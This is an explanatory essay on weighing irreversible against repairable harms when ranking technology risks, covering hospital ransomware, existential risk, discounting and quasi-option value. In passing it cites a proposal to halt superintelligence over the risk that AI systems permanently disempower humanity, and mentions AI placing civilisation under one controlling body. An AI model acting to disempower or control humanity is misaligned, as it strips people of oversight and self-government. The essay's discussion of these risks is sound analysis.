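# How the irreversibility of harms should affect which technology risks get priority

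## What makes a harm irreversible, and what makes one repairable?

An irreversible harm is a loss that no feasible later action can undo at an acceptable cost. A repairable harm is one whose continuing effects people can later end or remedy. Economists, lawyers and philosophers first developed the distinction largely for environmental problems, such as the loss of a forest or a species. It also matters for new technology, where governments, companies and donors must decide which dangers to work on first.

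Two cases lie near opposite ends of the range from repairable to irreversible harm. In February 2026, attackers hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. The centre shut its clinics and cancelled elective procedures, while its hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open (Associated Press, *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack*, 2026). By 2 March, the clinics were reopening and preparing to rebook the patients they had turned away (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In the other case, which is hypothetical, someone releases an engineered pathogen that kills most of humanity. The deaths would be permanent, and the survivors may or may not be able to rebuild what they had.

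A planner with a limited safety budget has to choose where to spend on mitigation (work done beforehand that lowers the probability or size of a harm). Money spent on hospital networks can't also go to pathogen defence. If better tools are on the way, the planner could leave the repairable harms to them and spend today's money on the permanent ones, but this only works if the planner can tell which harms are which.

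### Two meanings of a loss that cannot be undone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. A government can tear up a new highway, but it cannot change what the land was used for in the month after the road opened. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly we describe it.

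Permanence also matters little by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't warrant a special policy. Sunstein considers the view that irreversibility makes a harm more serious, so that pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill. He accepts this but finds nothing distinctive in it, because permanence is then only one of the factors that make a harm large.

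Sunstein finds two meanings of irreversibility that are more informative. One is loss of flexibility. Clearing an old forest removes a choice that people might have made better a few years later, when they knew more. It can be worth paying a premium to keep that choice open, and economists call the extra value of doing so quasi-option value. The other meaning is loss of something unique. People object to the extinction of a tiger species partly because nothing else can substitute for it. Similarly, an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river, even if it carries the same water. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time.

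In his view, climate change best fits the flexibility meaning and species extinction best fits the uniqueness meaning. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) later applied both meanings to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics. Loss of flexibility is more useful for setting a budget because it implies a premium that analysts can at least try to estimate. Sunstein concedes that uniqueness supports no particular policy and offers only a way of thinking about what is at stake.

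### Four tests of reversibility

Sunstein also doubts that there is a clear line between reversible and irreversible harms, and suggests a continuum. To place a harm on it, it helps to ask whether anyone can restore the earlier state, what that would cost, how long it would take, and how likely it is to succeed.

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done is not enough. The earlier state may also be the wrong target for repair. US regulators assess oil-spill damage against a "baseline", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as the condition that natural resources would have been in without the spill. By that standard, a fish stock that was growing before a spill has not recovered when it regains its old size, because it would have been larger without the spill.

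A harm is irreversible in practice if undoing it would cost more than anyone will ever pay. Sunstein gives the example of lost forests, which people can restore, but sometimes only at a prohibitive price. A harm can also be irreversible in practice because recovery takes too long. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so Sunstein describes climate change as threatening to be irreversible for practical purposes, even though the gases do eventually leave. How long is too long depends on who needs the recovery, since one that takes three hundred years may save a civilisation but comes too late for everyone who lived through the loss.

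Irreversibility has to be defined in terms of probability because almost no harm is strictly impossible to reverse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Planning should depend on whether recovery has a realistic chance, not on such remote possibilities, and people usually have to estimate that chance before they know how things will turn out.

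### What repair does not give back

The Mississippi medical centre does well on all four tests. In *Cyberattack Update*, LouAnn Woodward (2026), who heads the centre, told staff on 27 February that the electronic records system would be back the next day and the clinics the following Monday. Experts had told the centre that recovery can take weeks or months elsewhere, and Woodward credited security measures already in place. How repairable a harm is depends partly on what people did before it happened.

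Even a quick repair does not undo the interim loss, which is what people suffer between the harm and its repair. Under the US oil-spill damage rule in the eCFR (1996), the online edition of federal regulations, making the public whole requires both returning the injured resources to baseline and compensating for interim losses from the date of the spill until recovery. Roughly, a harm that causes a loss of *d* a week and takes *w* weeks to repair produces an interim loss of *d* × *w*. Better tools can shorten *w*, but they cannot undo losses already suffered.

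Ransomware attacks on hospitals can cause deaths during those weeks. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay built a database of ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which hit 163 hospitals. They linked it to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but in different local markets. Before the study, it was unclear whether a week of reduced care would do much damage, because other research had found a good deal of overtreatment in hospitals.

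Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) shows both repairable and irreversible harm. Patient volume fell by 17–24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38 per cent. These are relative increases, so the absolute number of extra deaths depends on how many patients would have died anyway. The comparison across many attacks is stronger evidence than any single case because the timing of the attacks appears to have been close to random.

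After a ransomware attack on a London pathology provider in June 2024, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death (BBC, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, 2025). The attack also disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, and the attackers took patient data. In November 2026, a suspected ransomware attack led the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to suspend radiotherapy and cancel a day of chemotherapy (Antoniuk, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, 2026). The hospital can clean and restore its databases, but whether a delayed cancer treatment does lasting damage will vary from patient to patient.

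A hospital cyberattack is therefore too broad a category for the four tests, because it combines different kinds of harm. The computers can be repaired, the missed care is an interim loss, and the deaths are irreversible. A planner who classifies the whole attack as repairable will spend too little on preventing it.

### Tools that arrive before the harm, and tools that arrive after it

Deferral means leaving a problem until later, when people expect to have better tools. Sunstein gives the case for it in environmental policy, which is that future generations will almost certainly be richer and more knowledgeable, and so better able to handle the problems that arise in their time. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw no sense in making poorer people today pay for the problems of richer people in the future. Sunstein replies that waiting can also take choices away from future generations,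 for example by letting a species die out, which their wealth could not reverse.

The words "in their time" matter a great deal because a remedy's value depends on when it arrives. Suppose a laboratory will one day be able to design and mass-produce a vaccine within days of finding a new virus. If it has that ability before anyone can build an engineered pathogen, it may prevent most of the deaths, and the years in which nobody worked on the problem will have done little harm. If the ability comes a decade after the pathogen is released, it will protect only the survivors.

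The permanence of a harm does not by itself show that work on it must start now. It may be reasonable to defer work on an irreversible harm that cannot happen for thirty years, provided that the tools to prevent it will be ready and in use by then. It may not be reasonable to defer work on a repairable harm expected next year, because its interim loss will occur before any better tool exists. Much of that near-term damage is loss from unpreparedness, meaning harm suffered or benefit missed because society was not ready when a technology arrived.

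Repair also needs people to carry it out. The Mississippi hospitals had engineers, outside experts and a functioning state around them. A larger catastrophe leaves fewer people and institutions able to repair the damage, and human extinction would leave none.

### Existential catastrophe and the chance of recovery

That limiting case is called an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk, the risk of such a catastrophe, as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

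Bostrom points out that the world wars and the Spanish flu, though horrific, barely show on a graph of world population over the past century because the population kept growing. He argues that an existential catastrophe is different because it destroys the future, whereas a civilisation that recovers still has most of its future. His classes of existential risk therefore include "unrecovered collapse", in which humanity permanently loses much of its economic and technological capability. He adds that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

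Every death the engineered pathogen causes is irreversible, but whether it also causes an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors manage to do.

Greaves agrees that extinction alone is too narrow a definition, and her examples of other outcomes include a pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good. She is less happy with the word "potential". If it means the best future that is still possible, then a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown has destroyed no potential at all, since the best future remains open. Her preferred definition uses expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

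E[V] − E[V, if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V, if X])

where *V* is the value of how things turn out, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction, for which Greaves mentions 90 or 50 per cent. The phrase "if C" covers only what *C* would bring about, and leaves out any bad news that it would merely reveal.

For the same death toll, whether the pandemic counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the survivors' chance of rebuilding. To illustrate with invented numbers, let extinction be worth 0 and humanity's present prospects 100. After the pandemic, the future is worth 100 if the survivors rebuild and 5 if they never do. If the chance of rebuilding is *q*, the expected loss is 95 × (1 − *q*). If α, the share of expected value that must be lost, is 90 per cent, the pandemic counts as an existential catastrophe only if *q* is below about 5 per cent.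 If α is 50 per cent, it counts whenever *q* is below about 47 per cent.

Under this definition, a large enough burst of suffering could qualify even if everything then returned to normal. Greaves allows that one might add permanence as a separate condition to exclude such cases. The definition also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which, as she notes, some views in population ethics do not clearly support.

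### Six harms compared

The table applies the four tests to six harms. The entries are rough judgements, and the last column gives the chance of a full return to the earlier state.

| Harm | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost | Time | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records locked by ransomware | Yes, from backups or rebuilt systems | Staff time and lost revenue | Days to months | High |
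| Stolen patient data | Only in part: victims can change passwords, but not their medical history | Low for passwords; no price works for the rest | Never, for the rest | Near zero once copies spread |
| Published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) | No: the developer can withdraw its own copy, but not other people's | Prohibitive | Never, though newer models may make the old one matter less | Near zero after wide download |
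| Deaths | No | No sum is enough | Never | None by any known means |
| A lost species | Probably not, in Sunstein's view | High, perhaps for no more than a substitute | Unknown | Low |
| Collapse of civilisation after a pandemic | Perhaps, if enough people and knowledge survive | The labour of generations | Decades to centuries, or never | Disputed |

In the rows for stolen data and model weights, the loss of control over a file is irreversible, but the damage that follows may or may not be repairable. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but no one can make an employer forget a diagnosis. If criminals use a published model to break into computers, the owners can often restore the machines, whereas if someone uses one to help make a pathogen, the deaths are final. If a published model never hurts anyone, its release is irreversible but not a harm. We therefore have to apply the tests twice in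 such cases, first to the release and then to each kind of damage it could lead to.

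## Does a permanent harm deserve more weight than its size already gives it?

A planner who has sorted harms with the four tests still has to rank them. The simplest method is to multiply how bad a harm is each year by the number of years it lasts, and put the largest totals first. Permanence then matters a great deal, but only because a harm that never ends keeps adding to its total. Some people think a permanent loss should get extra weight on top of its total.

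### Counting the years

Suppose harm A reduces welfare by 100 units a year for ten years, until people repair it, for a total loss of 1,000 units. Harm B reduces welfare by only 5 units a year, but nobody can ever repair it. If we add up B's yearly losses forever, the total is infinite, as it is for every other permanent harm, however slight. A town that had permanently lost a footpath would then take priority over a town facing ten years without clean water.

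In practice the total is finite, because whatever B damages would have disappeared sooner or later anyway. If B is the loss of the fish in a river, it stops costing anything once the river would have dried up. The yearly chance of such an end is the background hazard, *r*. The chance that the river would still be there after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected cost of B is

5 + 5(1 − *r*) + 5(1 − *r*)² + … = 5/*r*

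At a background hazard of 1 per cent a year, B costs 500 units, half as much as A. At 0.1 per cent it costs 5,000, five times as much as A. The ranking flips at 0.5 per cent. (The same hazard also trims A's ten years slightly, which moves the flip to about 0.51 per cent.)

Doubling B's total because B is permanent would count the same years twice. If B lasted only ten years, it would do about 50 units of harm. Permanence already multiplies that by ten at a hazard of 1 per cent, and by a hundred at 0.1 per cent. Bostrom, who cares about permanent losses more than most, measures how serious a risk is by how many people are at risk, how badly they would be affected and how probable the harm is, with no separate bonus for permanence. Permanence raises the number of people, since a permanent harm reaches later generations too.

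Extra weight for permanence can look necessary when an assessment covers too short a period. Over only thirty years, B's harm comes to no more than 150 units, but a longer assessment would correct this. Discounting, which gives later harms less weight, has a similar effect: at 7 per cent a year, B's harm is about 71 units and A's about 700. One reason to discount is that a future benefit may never arrive, and the background hazard measures that risk. Another is a bare preference for benefits that come sooner. David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that many philosophers find this preference hard to justify.

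The right hazard depends on what the harm damages. A wooden bridge may last a few more decades, while humanity may last far longer. Thorstad treats a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.22 per cent a year, as a pessimistic estimate. If B lasts as long as humanity does, it does about 2,240 units of harm even at that rate and outranks A without any bonus.

### A war that kills nearly everyone

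The best-known case for putting irreversible risks first also rests on duration. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1 per cent of people survive, their descendants may have nearly all of that time.

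Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, some 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He therefore proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He grants that there are other moral ends. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi have since criticised the rule for dividing possible futures too neatly into catastrophe and success.

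Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had earlier used the same reasoning to argue that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. That is a strong reason for faster progress, but galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

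These sums are based on an impersonal view, in which possible future people also count. The result is different on a person-affecting view, in which only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose count. In a world of eight billion, the war with survivors kills about 7.9 billion people, and the war without survivors kills about 80 million more. If we count only those deaths, the difference between peace and the war with survivors is greater than the difference between the two wars, as most people think.

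Bostrom accepts much of this. If nobody alive today will live to see the settled galaxies, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He puts that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but does not override everything else. If some people alive now might live long enough to benefit, they have reason to want speed as well as safety, because some of them will die while they wait.

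Some current rankings of technology risks follow Parfit's pattern. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that governments halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They list other dangers from AI, including war, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state oppression, and judge that humanity can probably survive them. They rank these below the "greater and more irreversible risk" that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Irreversibility makes that loss larger, but a ranking also needs probabilities. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A reader who thought extinction from AI a thousand times less likely could agree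 with them about permanence and still work on preventing biological weapons first.

### What continuing danger does to the value of survival

Bostrom's sums assume that people who escape one catastrophe go on to enjoy the whole future. Thorstad objects that they will face other dangers, any of which could end it. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, each century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

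*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything we can expect after it. The value of the action is therefore

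*f* × *r* × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more room for improvement but also shortens the future that the improvement protects. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth no more than halving a risk of 2 per cent, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

If we measure progress in percentage points instead of fractions of the existing risk, a pessimist should value safety work less than an optimist does. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.01 × *v*/0.2, or five years of human existence. With Bostrom's billion-year future, the same cut was worth ten million years.

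Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half a century of life at today's value. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. Spreading the benefit over time doesn't help much either. In the original model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth only about 0.56 of a century.

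He takes the point further in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Bostrom's cut of one millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. The risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long. Pessimists put this century's risk roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

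In the same paper, Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of defences against biological catastrophe. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth, with a population of ten billion lasting a million years if all goes well. At a 2 per cent chance of biological catastrophe each century, their method gives a cost of about 12 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad allows for a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, which raises the cost to $50. If the money lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life saved, so biological defence is far better value than them at 12 cents and worse value at $250, even though extinction is equally permanent in all three estimates.

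### Could the danger pass?

The main reply to Thorstad is that existential risk may be high now and much lower later. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Some dangers do seem tied to a single step. The danger of building the first superintelligence might end once people have built one safely, but the danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do.

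To test the reply, *High risk, low reward* gives the model *n* centuries of high risk *r*, followed by a lower risk *s* in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than one century's value. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth. If the danger never passes, this value is 0.1.

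| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Survival has enormous value, then, only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither explains how greater wisdom would cut the risk so far and so fast. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts this century's existential risk at about one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six in total. A pathogen or a hostile AI might also reach the other planets.

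Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more convincing. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that the model ties risk to consumption, while most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Thorstad does not consider whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks.

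The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. If a planner gives a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, where cutting the risk is worth 160 centuries, that chance adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value. This is sixteen times what cutting the risk is worth if the danger never passes. If later risks were even lower than in that case, the same chance would add far more.

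Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, sees no reason to presume a 1 per cent chance that the versions of the hypothesis that give survival enormous value are true. For these versions to be true, risk must be 10–20 per cent this century, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and stay that low for a million years or more. People can invent any number of extreme futures, good and bad, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

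In the comments, Yetter-Chappell answers that the figure was only an illustration. He was objecting that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He is right that an unlikely future can still supply most of the expected value, but whether it does depends on how unlikely it is. In the model, each tenfold fall in the later risk makes a safe future about ten times as valuable. The safest futures therefore dominate the expected value if the probability of reaching them falls by less than a factor of ten at each step, but not if it falls by more. Neither philosopher has evidence that would settle how fast it falls.

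### Arguments for extra weight

The considerations so far depend on how long a loss lasts and how many people it affects. Anyone who argues for giving permanent harms extra weight has to identify something else about permanence that matters.

One possible reason to give permanent harms extra weight is that they can destroy something unique. Spiekermann (2019) notes in *Irreversible Losses* that an irreversible loss affects all the generations that follow. Yet people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about someone filling in a local pond, which may be just as permanent. This seems to be because the reef is worth more. If so, analysts should include that worth in the yearly cost of losing it, as many already try to do. Sunstein describes "existence value", which is what people would pay to preserve a place or species they will never see, and reports that US federal courts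 have told agencies to consider it when assessing damage to natural resources. An analyst who counts only the reef's ticket sales sets the yearly cost too low, but adding weight for permanence would raise the value of the pond as well as the reef.

Those who give extra weight to the loss of unique things can answer that no yearly figure captures the loss of a reef. Even if they are right, Sunstein concedes that uniqueness supports no particular policy, so planners cannot use it to decide how much more to spend on the reef than on a hospital.

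A stronger reason to give permanent harm extra weight is that it limits later people's freedom to choose. In *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that we do not know which ideas of a good life distant generations will hold. An irreversible loss narrows their options, and some of the lost options may matter more to them than to us. Part of this argument is quasi-option value. The rest is a moral claim that present people should not settle such matters for everyone who comes later. Spiekermann treats possible duties to future generations as a reason in its own right, though he says theories of such duties are hard to spell out.

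The best objection is that caution closes options too. In one of Sunstein's examples, if a government delays an oil project in Alaska, nobody can have the oil in the meantime. A society that gives up a technology to keep its rivers wild may leave its grandchildren with fewer medicines. Anyone concerned with later people's freedom therefore has to compare the options that each policy leaves open, and will favour preserving things that are hard to replace and that many different kinds of society might want. This concern also applies less well to extinction than to the loss of a reef or a free constitution, because after extinction nobody is left to have fewer options.

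Some permanent harms also cannot be compensated. A company can pay a farmer for a flooded crop, but it cannot pay someone it has killed, and extinction would leave nobody to pay. US law reflects this difference. Sunstein describes how federal courts apply a special kind of precaution when a project threatens irreparable environmental harm and someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the project before the case is decided.

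This too is mostly a matter of size. If the farmer loses 100 units in the flood and the company pays 80, the farmer is down 20. If no payment is possible, the loss stays at 100, so the totals already include the difference. People can also be compensated for a risk in advance, as when workers in dangerous jobs earn higher wages. That leaves people who never agreed to the risk and whom nobody pays before or after, such as those in other countries or not yet born. They have a real complaint, but it is about who may impose a risk on whom, and it applies equally to a repairable harm that the company never repairs.

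### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these disputes by counting only the kinds of benefit governments already count. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

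They propose a package of measures for the US government that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

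- A global catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- US agencies put a money value on preventing one expected death, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
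- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year brings it down to $646 billion.

The package passes the test even on these cautious figures. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefits, about $517 billion, is more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If we also use the department's main value of $11.8 million per death prevented and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

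The 0.1 points is the least certain figure. Shulman and Thornley admit that they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their most cautious values, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. If it worked only half as well as they assume, it would fail the test on those values but still pass with the higher value per death and the lower discount rate.

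The pandemic measures have firmer support because they do not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and they expect the measures to cost less than that.

None of these calculations gives extra weight to permanence. A death in a nuclear war counts the same as a death on the road, which is just as final. Shulman and Thornley do suggest a higher value for deaths in a catastrophe, but because they are more unpleasant, as US and British officials have suggested for deaths from cancer. Thorstad's challenge also has little force here, because the case does not depend on a long future. He accepts in *High risk, low reward* that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some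 work on existential risk.

Shulman and Thornley also explain why governments should not rely on the value of the far future. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of that loss. A government that acted on this view might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley argue that one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

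Shulman and Thornley's approach gives little support to measures that mostly benefit later generations, such as refuges designed to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. They would have governments spend what present citizens are willing to pay for such measures, and leave it to the people who care most about the long-term future to persuade those citizens to pay more.

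## When is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

Shulman and Thornley's calculation, like Thorstad's, relies on current estimates of probability. A planner who expects to know more next year may prefer to wait, but an irreversible step now would make that impossible. Two papers from 1974 showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before choosing. Including this value can justify more care over permanent harms than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would.

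Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that damage the environment. In their main example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Nobody could bring it back, so if the authorities expect to learn more about its value, Arrow and Fisher would reduce the expected benefits of clearing the forest now "to reflect the loss of options it entails".

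Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts often replace each unknown quantity with its average and then choose the option with the best total. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible decisions too often. The result holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who values a certain 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 equally.

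### A two-period example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of a new technology this year or make everyone wait until next year. Release this year brings a benefit of 4 units at once. After that, the technology will turn out either to do good worth 10 units, with probability 0.7, or to do harm worth 20 units, with probability 0.3. Nobody can withdraw it after release, just as nobody can recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them. The expected value of releasing it now is

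4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 5

If the government waits, it loses the early benefit of 4. But suppose researchers find out during the year whether the technology is good or harmful. The government will then release it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

If nobody learns anything during the year, the government will face the same odds as before. It will still release the technology, because the expected value of a release is 7 − 6 = 1, which is above zero. Waiting is therefore worth 7 with learning and 1 without it. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value.

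An analyst who works only with averages would compare 5 for release now with 1 for release next year and 0 for no release, and would recommend release now. The government would then do 2 units worse than if it had waited for the research.

| Choice | First year | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 4 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 5 |
| Wait and learn | 0 | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
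| Wait without learning | 0 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, and withdraw if harmful | 4 | 0.7 × 10 | 11 |

The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If the government could withdraw the technology as soon as it learned the truth, before any harm occurred, releasing it now would be worth 11. This is well above the value of waiting, because the government would get the early benefit and could still act on what it learned.

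Most real cases lie between the first row and the last. Suppose the government can withdraw a harmful technology at a cost of *c*, which includes any interim loss. Releasing now is then worth 11 − 0.3*c*. This is more than 7 as long as *c* is below about 13.3, so in this example releasing now can be justified even if withdrawing the technology would be expensive.

### How large is the premium?

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general formula. Applied to the example, with *X* as the payoff after the first year, it becomes

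quasi-option value = E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0)

The first part is what the government can expect if it learns *X* before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it has to choose using only the average of *X*. The first can never be smaller than the second, because a government that learns *X* can still make the choice it would have made without knowing it. Neither part assumes that the government is risk-averse.

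In the example, all 6 units come from the possibility of bad news, which has a probability of 0.3 and would let the government avoid a harm of 20. Good news would not change the decision, since the government would have released the technology next year anyway.

A more promising technology therefore doesn't always strengthen the case for hurrying. If the good outcome were worth 100 units instead of 10, release now would be worth 68 and waiting would be worth 70. Waiting would still be better by 2 units, because it gives up only the first year's benefit of 4. The size of the good outcome affects the choice only if delay loses part of it, for example because people die while they wait for a medicine.

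Fisher and Hanemann also derive a decision rule for cases where a planner who could learn nothing more would take the irreversible step next year. Taking it now makes sense only if the immediate gain is larger than the quasi-option value. In the example, the gain is 4 and the quasi-option value is 6, so the government should wait. If the gain were 7, it should go ahead. The quasi-option value is the most the government should give up to keep its choice open.

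Fisher and Hanemann estimate the quasi-option value in a partly hypothetical case from the Mexican state of Jalisco, where searchers found a wild relative of corn in a remote mountain area. The plant grows back every year and is immune to several major corn viruses. They assume that preserving the land has a 25 per cent chance of leading to a cheaper kind of corn, with a benefit of at most $6.82 billion. On average, development has much larger future benefits than preservation, at $3.111 billion against $0.763 billion, but the quasi-option value is still $328 million. Developing the land now is therefore worthwhile only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preserving it by more than that amount.

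Few other estimates exist. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested that the option to wait can be worth a lot. To commit to an improvement now, instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them, people would need compensation equal to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, however. The premium for keeping a choice open therefore has to be estimated case by case.

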